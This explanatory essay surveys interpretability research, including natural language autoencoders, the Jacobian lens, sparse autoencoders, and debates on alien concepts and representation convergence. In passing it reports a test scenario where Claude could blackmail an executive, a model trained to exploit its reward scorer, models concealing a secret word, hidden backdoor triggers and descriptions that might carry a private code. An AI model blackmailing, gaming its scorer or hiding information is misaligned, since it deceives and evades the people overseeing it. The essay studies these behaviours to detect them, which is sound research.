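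This pattern occurs in existing text and affects different models in the same way. It may also be easier for people to detect than it seems. Slightly warmer opening phrases, for example, could be too subtle to notice in any one pair but add up over 25,000 pairs, like the thousand weak pixels. Researchers could test this by showing people selected and random pairs, telling them after each guess whether they were right, and seeing whether they learn to tell them apart.

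## How much of a language model's internal state can be put into words?

Hu and colleagues turned unreadable lists of numbers back into an English instruction. Other researchers have tried to translate any of a language model's activations into English. The model has a separate activation at each layer for each word or piece of a word. The best translations recover most of the variation in these activations, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that people can understand the activations.

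### From numbers to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

1. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of one word of a fixed prompt. It writes four or five short snippets of text about it.
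2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those snippets and computes a list of numbers that should match the original activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to shrink the squared difference between the two lists. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, as training makes it more likely to write the kinds of description that led to a good match.

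Unmodified copies produce nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because they were never trained on such input. The researchers therefore began with a warm-up, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote down what a language model would probably be keeping track of at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. During the main training, they penalised the verbaliser for drifting far from this style of writing.

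The measure of success is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of always guessing the average activation).

If always guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt activations give an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm-up, and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training on three Claude models. It rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size took several times as much training as the last. The researchers stopped at a practical budget, so 0.8 may not be the maximum.

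### Swapping a rabbit for a mouse

Some of the descriptions clearly match something that affects the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and ended with a starving rabbit. The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the model's own activation at that point. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

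In a stricter version of the experiment, the researchers replaced Opus 4.6's activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, but the rhyme did not change. The same replacement worked on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. The failure on Opus 4.6 may mean that the researchers chose the wrong layer, or that the rebuilt activation had lost necessary information.

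The descriptions have also led researchers to facts they could check elsewhere. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and had a verbaliser describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word.

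### Invented names

The descriptions also contain a lot of false detail. For a text about Korean royal records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were right about a text's theme more often than about names or quotations, and recommend reading them for themes.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in four autoencoders Anthropic had released for other companies' open models. They used a language model as a judge to split each description into single claims and compare them with the text the studied model had read. In a separate test, the judge was given only the description and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

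| Model under study | Correct continuation picked | Claims that the text contradicts or does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can apparently be useful even when most of it is false. One text explained that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description, from Lek and colleagues' own autoencoder for Qwen, correctly conveyed that the text was about somebody's real name, but it gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames look a little like "Grizzell". A false name that shares some letters with the true one may help the reconstructor, and training would then favor keeping it.

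The judge compared the claims with the text, so these percentages are not quite error rates for descriptions of the activation. "Rabbit" did not appear in the first line of the couplet, but it was a good description of what the model was about to do. The Kristopher Ellis example cannot be defended in this way.

At Anthropic, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved.

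### What a score of 0.7 leaves open

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, as a street address identifies a house without describing it. A sentence could let the reconstructor produce the right activation while giving a reader a wrong account of what that activation does. An early result by Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, supports their argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his system's descriptions were enough to find the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but Chalnev did not take this as evidence that the descriptions were good. Simple linear probes classified the same activations better than his decoder did, so the activations held readable information that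 the text did not convey well.

The text could also carry information in a private code. The training objective doesn't require the snippets to make sense to people, and in some early runs without the warm-up they became garbled even as the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the finished systems for a code by shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so little of the information seems to depend on exact wording or order.

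Those tests would miss a code made of ordinary false statements. If the verbaliser mentioned a Danish king whenever the text was about contract law, the mention would survive translation into French and still mislead the reader. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a similar case in which the reconstruction depended on a false claim.

In an August 2026 experiment that Lek and colleagues discuss, researchers tested how much the warm-up summaries matter. They trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The first scored 0.70 and the second 0.68. A language model checked their claims against the text and judged 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's. Even the first autoencoder's figure had fallen from 21% before the main training.

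Training did remove useless text. When the researchers ended every summary with the sentence that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 steps. The false summaries were still useful because they usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the second autoencoder's score. The model and training set were also small. Still, two descriptions can evidently get nearly the same score even when one is much less true than the other.

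A description can also get no credit for true information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, pictured here as arrows pointing north, south, east and west. A description that says "east or west" rules out half of them. But the average of east and west is the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the description gets no credit. Lek and colleagues built a version that rewards a description for narrowing down the possible activations. It kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

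Finally, variance is a poor guide to importance. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first tracks the topic and has a variance of 99, and the second tracks whether a secret password is present and has a variance of 1. A description that gives the topic perfectly but omits the password scores 0.99. If the password determines whether the model deletes a user's files, that description leaves out the more important of the two numbers.

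The missing part could equally be noise, or variation that later layers ignore. A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean that people understand 70% of an activation, or that they cannot understand the other 30%.

### Words that a model is disposed to say

A second Anthropic project, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), looked for the parts of an activation that could lead the model to say a particular word. It used a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, named after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of how each output changes when each input changes slightly.

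For a given layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activation at one word would change the model's final layer at that word and at every later one. They average the result over positions and over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in the activation).

To read a new activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last step, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score:

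word scores = W · norm(J · activation).

W is the model's own table for turning its final layer into word scores, and norm rescales its input. The reading consists of the highest-scoring words.

Averaging over many texts separates a general disposition to say a word from effects specific to one text. In a question about legs, a nudge towards "spider" might raise the score of "eight". Over a thousand texts on other subjects, that link mostly averages out, leaving the nudge's tendency to make the model say "spider" at some point.

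When researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. This shows that the words the lens found were part of the computation, at least when the swap worked.

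Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. They found that the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in real activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

The part of a representation inside the J-space affects the model's answers far more than its share of the variance suggests. The researchers split each concept's representation in the model into the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They then tried to change which item the model said it was thinking of. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

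### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues tested what the J-space is needed for by removing the ten strongest word directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to output next, so the test would affect its internal reasoning more than its output. The table shows the results for Sonnet 4.5 under the heaviest suppression.

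| Almost unaffected | Worse than the smaller, intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions with no answers to choose from |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising |
| Judging whether a review is positive | Completing analogies |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translating |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher |
| | Writing sonnets |
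| | Reasoning in several steps, where accuracy fell to near zero |

The suppressed model still wrote fluently. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps partly substituted for the J-space.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not involve the J-space. The trivia result complicates that claim, because the model could still recognise a fact among four options but became much worse at producing one without being given options.

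The same information can be inside the J-space for one task and outside it for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and "Victor Hugo" instead of "Gabriel García Márquez" when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

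The result was even clearer for line lengths. When the model continued a text whose lines were about equally long, it broke its own lines in roughly the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked the model how long the line was, and altering them changed its answer but never its line breaks.

### Unsayable for the model, clear to people

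Nine-tenths of a language model's internal state lies outside the part that the model can put into words, but people may still be able to understand some of it. Most people cannot say how they keep their balance on a bicycle, though physicists and physiologists can explain a good deal of it. Similarly, the model uses a character count to place line breaks without having that count ready to report, though any reader can grasp the idea.

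Much of what researchers have identified outside the J-space is of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues examined features from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of learned dictionary that Gorton and Lewis used on image networks. After they set aside features that only make the model output a particular word next, at most about 15% of the dictionary lay in the J-space at any layer. The features furthest from it mostly tracked routine details of text and code that people already have concepts for. One responded to the variable in a countdown loop, another to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and a third to section headings in academic papers.

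Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) may be unable to describe the trigger, even when researchers can detect it by other means. Because a verbaliser is a copy of the model, it might be unable to describe the trigger too.

People also can't always use the words that the J-lens reads from the model. The lens can show only words that the model stores as a single piece, so "photosynthesis" appears as the fragment "phot". At some layers and positions, Gurnee and colleagues could not make sense of the top words, though they did not measure how often this happens. They suggest that the cause could be noise in the averaging, a concept without a one-piece name, or real content that they failed to recognise. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the readings are mostly noise,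 and the researchers don't know whether those layers hold nothing that the model could say or the lens fails there.

The group's "oracle lens" avoids the one-piece limit by describing activations in phrases. At one point in a test scenario where Claude could blackmail an executive, the J-lens showed only "black", while the oracle lens produced "personal leverage over him". Its phrases explained 31% of the variance on average, after the researchers rescaled the activations so that every direction of variation counted about equally. Because of this rescaling, the figure can't be compared with the 10% for the J-space or the 0.6 to 0.8 for Anthropic's autoencoders. Choosing a scale means deciding how much each direction matters, and no scale is obviously the right one for measuring how much people understand.

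### Labels that don't fit and variance that nobody has named

Sparse autoencoders have a different problem, which is that their features come without descriptions. As Šekrst and Geld point out, training rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing activations from a few features, and unreadable features would work just as well as readable ones. A person or another model has to label each feature afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most and naming what they have in common. The standard test of a label is whether it predicts when the feature will be active on other text.

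That check cannot distinguish what the entry tracks from something that usually goes with it. If every text about elections in the collection also contained percentages, the labels "elections" and "percentages" would predict equally well, and the wrong label would fail only on new text where one appeared without the other. This is the shortcut problem again, but here the person writing the label takes the shortcut. The strongest examples can also mislead by fitting a clear pattern that the weaker ones don't, as Zimmermann and colleagues found with units in image networks.

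Entries that are easy to label can also miss the important idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores a model's answers. One supposed flaw was that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The sparse autoencoder had an entry for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of exploiting the scoring system, and it did not reliably help an automated investigator find the cause of the odd behaviour. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder did help. Both tools were trained without the texts that had taught the model about the flaws, but the natural language autoencoder started as a copy of the model and so inherited some knowledge of them. Superposition makes such gaps hard to spot, because a missing idea may be spread across many entries that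 each have a sensible label.

The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary leave out part of each activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models. With about 16,000 features per layer, the dictionaries failed to rebuild from 6% of the variance at the first layer to 53% at layer 22 of 26 on the study's test prompts. Even perfect labels for every feature would therefore leave more than half of the variance at layer 22 undescribed.

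A larger dictionary would probably recover some of that remainder. Some of it may be noise, and some may be familiar ideas that a sum of a few directions represents poorly. It could also include patterns for which people have no concept. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the percentages alone. They could start by deleting the unexplained part from the model's activations and seeing which abilities the model loses, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the J-space. This would not require interpreting the part. If nothing changed, the remainder would probably be noise or unused information. If the model lost an ability, researchers would know where to look for a pattern that no existing label covers.

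## Could a network hold a concept that no human could grasp?

If no existing label covers a pattern, people may just not have named it yet, or it may be an alien concept. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish these cases using two sets, C_M for the concepts a machine can understand and C_H for those its human interpreter can understand. The set C_M \ C_H contains the machine's concepts that people lack. People could learn some of these with effort, or from a good translation or explanation. The rest are alien concepts, which matter to the model's computation but cannot be translated into human terms.

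Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that concepts no human could grasp are rare or absent. The strong form of the conjecture is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of it. The strong form allows people as much time as they need, along with notes, tools and concise explanations.

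Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for the principle and leave the explanatory complexity class undefined. Until someone defines it, the strong form is hard to refute, because a defender could place any counterexample outside the class. The weak form depends on how one measures "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using variance explained, which can give almost no weight to something as important as a secret password.

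Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to a result about computers, that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps some minds can likewise explain any other mind of the same class. But simulating a network is much easier than understanding it. A person could calculate the output of a language model with 7 billion weights by hand. At one multiplication a second, the first word would take about 220 years, and the person still wouldn't know why the model chose it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that such a record of every step always exists and usually explains little. They want an explanation whose length grows more slowly than the number of weights and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. The comparison with computers gives no reason to think such an explanation exists.

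### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They propose that language models may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists, and support this with an argument about the sizes of infinite sets.

1. At a given layer, a network is in some state, which is a list of activations. Treat the set of possible states as infinite, as it would be if each activation could be any real number.
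2. A property divides the states into those that have it and those that do not. Every subset of the states is therefore a property, whether it means "the model is representing Paris" or nothing at all.
3. A description is a finite string of symbols, such as a sentence, a formula or a computer program. All such strings can go into one list, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. The properties that have descriptions can therefore go into a list too.
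4. Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every subset of an infinite set. To see why, pick a different state for each property on the list. Make a new set that includes the first state only if it lacks the first property, the second state only if it lacks the second property, and so on. The new set differs from every property on the list in at least one state.
5. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

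(Step 4 may seem to have just described the missing set. But that description belongs to a richer language, one that can talk about the first language's descriptions, and the richer language leaves out sets of its own.)

The proof is valid, but it applies to any describer that uses finite strings, including another network, as much as to people. It also doesn't show that any network uses properties that have no finite description, and there is good reason to think that none does. A network's weights and design are a finite description of it. If its later layers treat some states one way and the rest another way, anyone with the weights can find out exactly which states are which by running the network. No computer program could test for a property that no finite string describes, so no program could use such a property to make a prediction.

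Pierucci and colleagues concede much of this. They note that most subsets of the states are arbitrary and should not count as representations, and that it is an empirical question which properties a trained model uses. They also acknowledge that real networks store numbers with finite precision, so the set of states is finite. Every property can therefore be described, if only by listing the states that have it, and the remaining problem is the length of the description.

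A layer of 100 units that can only be on or off has about 10³⁰ states, and describing an arbitrary property of those states would take a yes or no for each one. A network with a million 16-bit weights can be written down in 16 million bits, so the properties it computes are extremely unusual in having such short descriptions. But 16 million bits is still far too much for anyone to hold in mind. Whether people can grasp what the network does depends on whether a much shorter description exists and how much accuracy it would lose, and neither can be determined by counting possible properties.

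### Looking where the labels are

Pierucci and colleagues also ask why, if networks could represent so many things, researchers keep finding familiar ones. They call this a Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody had seen any aliens. They answer that most methods, including probes, start from a human concept. Some compare a network's units with a fixed vocabulary of objects and textures, and others begin with a description of a personality trait. Even when a method finds features without labels, researchers usually judge it by whether they can label the results afterwards.

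This criticism is fair, and it makes the long list of familiar concepts in networks weak evidence against unfamiliar ones. But it isn't evidence for them either. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect a large overlap with human concepts.

Pierucci and colleagues give hypothetical examples of unfamiliar concepts. One is a single feature that responds to deceptive promises, musical cadences that resolve unexpectedly, exceptions that change the meaning of a legal rule, and late steps that change a program's result. People would call this "an expectation that turns out wrong", but the network's grouping might be more precise. Another example is the point halfway between a model's activations for "love" and for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. That point exists because one can average any two lists of numbers, but they say it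 is interesting only if the model does something systematic there.

Pierucci and colleagues also use a broader definition than Ayonrinde and Jaburi, which includes distinctions that people have no adequate concept for today but might learn later. They hope that researchers will eventually understand some of what they find. Even a confirmed example might therefore not be an alien concept.

Smell may be the closest thing to a real example of a concept that no human could grasp. Pierucci and colleagues describe the Principal Odor Map, a network that places molecules with similar smells close together. It also helps predict how the noses, brains and behaviour of distantly related animals respond to a molecule. People lack words for most of the map's regions, but they can use the map and smell the molecules, so the lack of words doesn't put it beyond their understanding.

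### Naming a concept and grasping it

Philosophers have asked similar questions about foreign languages and other animals, and Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss the case of neural networks in *Making AI Intelligible*. They imagine a network trained to detect stop signs. Adversarial examples suggest that it responds to a complicated relation among the pixels that usually but not always accompanies stop signs. They think that almost certainly no human could really grasp this relation, and that human language may have no way to express it. They then name it "property S" and remark that the name gives language a way to express it.

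The joke has a serious point, because it is easy to name a feature without understanding it. In a later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) distinguish two ways of borrowing a word from a machine. In the first, people stipulate that "gloobish" means "has the feature that makes the system's red light flash". They could then use the word correctly by watching the light, but they would learn nothing about the feature. To gain the concept, they would need "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, and Cappelen and Dever are unsure what relation between people and machines would make that possible.

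One way to grasp such a concept is to learn it from examples. Cappelen and Dever imagine a system that searches medical records, weather reports and traffic data to find out why people in a town are dying younger. It finds a factor that fits no existing category such as disease or violence. With enough cases, people might learn to recognise the factor, as pathologists and others learned to recognise tumour cells beside fat. If they could not, they might still find a familiar concept close enough to be useful.

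This works only if the system sorts things into categories. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a program that makes maps and keeps redesigning its own methods. It might combine distance, time and politics in a single layout where each symbol has meaning only in relation to all the others. Its output would contain no category that people could learn from examples. A partial account might still help, just as a verbal description of a painting captures some of what it shows.

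Their most optimistic suggestion uses the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers's idea of the extended mind, which holds that a notebook someone constantly relies on can be part of that person's memory. If an AI system could similarly be part of someone's mind, the person might gain its concepts. This would eliminate alien concepts largely by redefining what counts as the person's mind. Anyone checking the system's judgement would still have only a biological brain to check it with.

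The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that the idea of a completely untranslatable way of thinking makes no sense. To treat a creature's sounds as speech, we have to find beliefs and desires that explain them, and doing so already begins to translate them. If translation failed completely, we would have no reason to think there was anything to translate. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might recognise that a system was sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories matched its own. They add that Davidson's method may not apply to AI systems, which may have no beliefs or desires for a translator to find.

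The first reply is stronger for neural networks. A network's accurate predictions on new data are evidence that it has found a real pattern, whether or not anyone can translate it. Davidson also argued that when translation fails only in part, nothing can settle whether the speakers have different concepts or just different beliefs. Researchers who study a network have evidence that Davidson's translator lacked, because they can change the network's activations one at a time and observe the effects. His argument makes it unlikely that a network trained on human text would be entirely alien, but it allows for individual alien concepts among many shared ones.

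Pierucci and colleagues also compare their idea to Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* Nagel argued that someone could know all the objective facts about a bat and still not be able to imagine its experience. The comparison supports them less than it seems to, because people did manage to explain how echolocation works, strange as that sense is, and they understand it well enough to build sonar. They still lack the bat's experience, but an interpretability researcher doesn't need to know what it is like to be a network, if it is like anything.

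### Do networks converge?

The best reason to expect few alien concepts would be that all good predictors learn the same concepts. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as networks become more capable, their activations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from pictures and others from text. If human brains were converging on the same model, the set of machine concepts C_M and the set of human concepts C_H would become more alike as networks improved.

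To test for convergence, researchers might give 1,001 photographs to one network and their captions to another. For each photograph, they list the ten others with the most similar activations, do the same for its caption, and count how many items appear on both lists. If the networks were unrelated, an average of 1% of the items on one list would also appear on the other by chance. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment, compare how strongly all pairs of items are related in each network.

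*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the whole-arrangement measures rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, because wider layers score higher by chance. By a rough calculation from the paper's formula, two layers of pure random noise compared on 1,000 items would score about 0.09 on centred kernel alignment, where 1 is a perfect match, if each layer had 100 numbers, and about 0.5 if each had 1,000. The other cause is depth, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could match by luck. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

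Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the items, so that a photograph of a dog might go with a caption about a boat. They recalculated the score for many shuffles, repeating the search for the best pair of layers each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling could plausibly produce. The convergence of the whole arrangement largely disappeared. The networks still matched significantly in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues call this more modest claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

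*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) challenges this correction, pointing out that the earlier comparison changed both the scale and the kind of information measured. The local measure used only the order of the items, while the global measures also used numerical similarities. When the researchers compared relations among items at both scales, agreement survived the shuffling test at both and generally grew with the models' capability. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain the dispute by ranking the different kinds of agreement from weak to strong. Huh and colleagues claimed one of the strongest kinds, but their evidence came from shared neighbours, which is one of the weakest.

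Some convergence therefore looks real, but shared neighbours are only indirect evidence of shared concepts. Two image networks might both place huskies next to wolves, one because of their fur and the other because of the snow behind them.

Evidence about single features bears more directly on whether people share them. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) split the activations of image networks into separate dimensions and measured how often similar dimensions appeared in other networks. Networks with more widely shared dimensions better predicted activity in the part of the macaque brain that recognises objects (a correlation of 0.74) and human judgements of which objects are alike (0.76). Training networks to match human judgements also made their dimensions more widely shared. These results suggest that people and monkeys share much of what networks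 have in common. But the correlations are across whole networks, so a network could score well overall and still contain some widely shared dimensions that no brain uses.

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is named after a biologist's term for the world as a species perceives it. The paper accepts that brains and networks share some structure, but argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict strong claims of universality. On this view, what a system represents depends partly on its senses and needs, which differ a good deal between a person and an image classifier.

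### When must a translation exist?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a theorem about when one mind's concepts must be translatable into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each explain the same observations using a latent, a hidden quantity that they do not observe directly. For two observations X₁ and X₂, the conditions are:

- **Agreement:** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
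- **Mediation:** once Alice knows the value of her latent, X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂. The same holds for Bob and his latent.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Alice's latent, and so is X₂.

A latent that meets the last two conditions is called natural. An example is the temperature of a gas once it has evened out. Anyone could work it out from either of two distant samples, and once they know it, the details of one sample don't help them predict the other any better.

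If Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's latent is. Both observations contain the value of Alice's latent, and by mediation everything they share passes through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent must contain that value too.

The converse also holds. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent, which would satisfy mediation, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if her latent can be worked out from X₁ alone. By the same argument, it must also be possible to work it out from X₂ alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. The theorem still holds approximately if the conditions are only approximately true.

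Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that each observation determines with certainty and that accounts for everything the observations have in common. In 2023, before this paper, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner objected that the mathematics of the wider theory, known as natural abstractions, did not yet support several of the theory's main claims.

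The agreement condition is the main obstacle to using the theorem here. AlphaZero predicts the results of chess positions better than grandmasters do, so the two do not assign the same probabilities. The theorem therefore does not apply to the concepts that give AlphaZero its advantage.

The toy pictures with 1,000 weak pixels show how this can happen with a simple pattern. Suppose X₁ is one half of the pixels and X₂ is the other half. The class, A or B, mediates between them because the noise in each pixel is independent. The class is also nearly redundant, since averaging the 500 pixels in either half gives the right class 98.7% of the time. It is therefore close to a natural latent, and any agent who predicted one half from the other as well as possible would need a latent that nearly determines the class. People looking at the pictures notice no connection between the halves, so they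 don't meet the agreement condition and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

Redundancy also depends on how one divides the observations. If X₁ and X₂ were single pixels, each would predict the class correctly only 54% of the time, so redundancy would fail.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, not that anyone can find or use it. Similarly, the product of two large prime numbers determines both of them, but recovering them can take too long to be practical.

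### Why agreement among machines is not enough

Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks could converge on the same distinction even if it can't be adequately described in human terms. Networks already share some features that people can't read. For example, faint patterns let one attack fool several image networks, and innocent-looking pairs of answers taught unrelated language models to flatter.

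Networks may also resemble one another for reasons that do not apply to people. They often learn from similar data by similar methods, and they can add up thousands of weak signals exactly. People have eyes that blur fine detail, can keep only a few things in mind at once, and often have to learn from a handful of examples. A concept useful to every large network might be useful only to something that can track thousands of quantities together.

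Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore separate two claims. The first is that all sufficiently large systems learn the same concepts. The second, weaker claim is that people can learn a machine's concepts from the right explanation, even if they would never have formed them on their own. Studies of convergence test the first claim, but Explanatory Optimism depends only on the second, so people might still be able to learn every concept they lack even if the first is false.

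The second claim needs evidence from trying to teach people such concepts. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study provide a little, but only for concepts that another network had already learned. A failed lesson would not show that no human could grasp a concept. The retina quiz, for example, taught people only one angle between two veins, and a better lesson might have taught them more.

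## Can an explanation be both faithful and understandable?

If one lesson fails, a better one might still work. Ilyas and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in 2019, writing that as long as image networks rely on non-robust features, "we cannot expect to have model explanations that are both human ...". If they are right, Explanatory Optimism is false for many ordinary image networks.

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

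1. Ordinary image networks rely on non-robust features.
2. People cannot perceive those features.
3. A faithful explanation has to include the features that the network relies on.
4. People cannot understand an explanation that includes features they cannot perceive.
5. So no explanation of such a network is both faithful and understandable.

The relabelling experiments are good evidence that networks rely on non-robust features. People pick up faint traces of these features when forced to choose between two pictures, but not enough to affect the argument. The weak step is the inference from "people cannot perceive a feature" to "people cannot understand an account of it". Ilyas and colleagues do not defend this step. Their summary just describes the features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans".

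### Seeing and understanding

A student can understand how astronomers work out from X-ray data that gas near a black hole has reached millions of degrees, even though people cannot see X-rays. Telescopes in orbit record the X-rays, and software turns the records into pictures with invented colours. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly compare the features in a network to subatomic particles, which physicists had to infer from their effects.

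These cases show that people can understand some features they cannot perceive, but not that they can understand all of them. Astronomers could interpret X-rays because physicists already had a theory of what hot gas emits. No comparable theory connects a faint pattern of pixels with cats, and the only accurate description of such a pattern might be a very long list of numbers.

Ilyas and colleagues may have used "human-meaningful" to mean only that an explanation points to something a viewer would recognise in the picture, as a heat map is supposed to. In that sense they are right, almost by definition. They are also right to criticise methods that make explanations look more natural by building in assumptions about what people find meaningful, because those assumptions can hide features the network uses. They draw a milder conclusion in their introduction, that nobody can pursue faithful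 and meaningful explanations separately from how the network is trained. This is easier to accept, since adversarial training changes which features a network uses.

### Adding on a circle

Numbers that look meaningless can have an understandable explanation, and a small network that does addition is an example. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, trained to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 40 + 90 is 130 − 113 = 17. The network saw the answers to 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to get nearly all the others right. Nobody would recognise addition by reading its roughly 225,000 weights.

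The researchers used a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of numbers into waves, to examine how the network's internal code for a number changed as the number went from 0 to 112. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had any real strength, and the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Each frequency works like a clock with 113 marks and one hand. At frequency 35, adding 1 to a number moves the hand 35 marks. The number 40 puts the hand at mark 44, after 12 full turns, and 90 puts it at mark 99. Adding the two marks gives 143, which is mark 30 on the next lap. This is also the mark for 17, which is the sum of 40 and 90 modulo 113.

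The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, and combines two positions x and y with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is approximately a weighted sum over the five frequencies k of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

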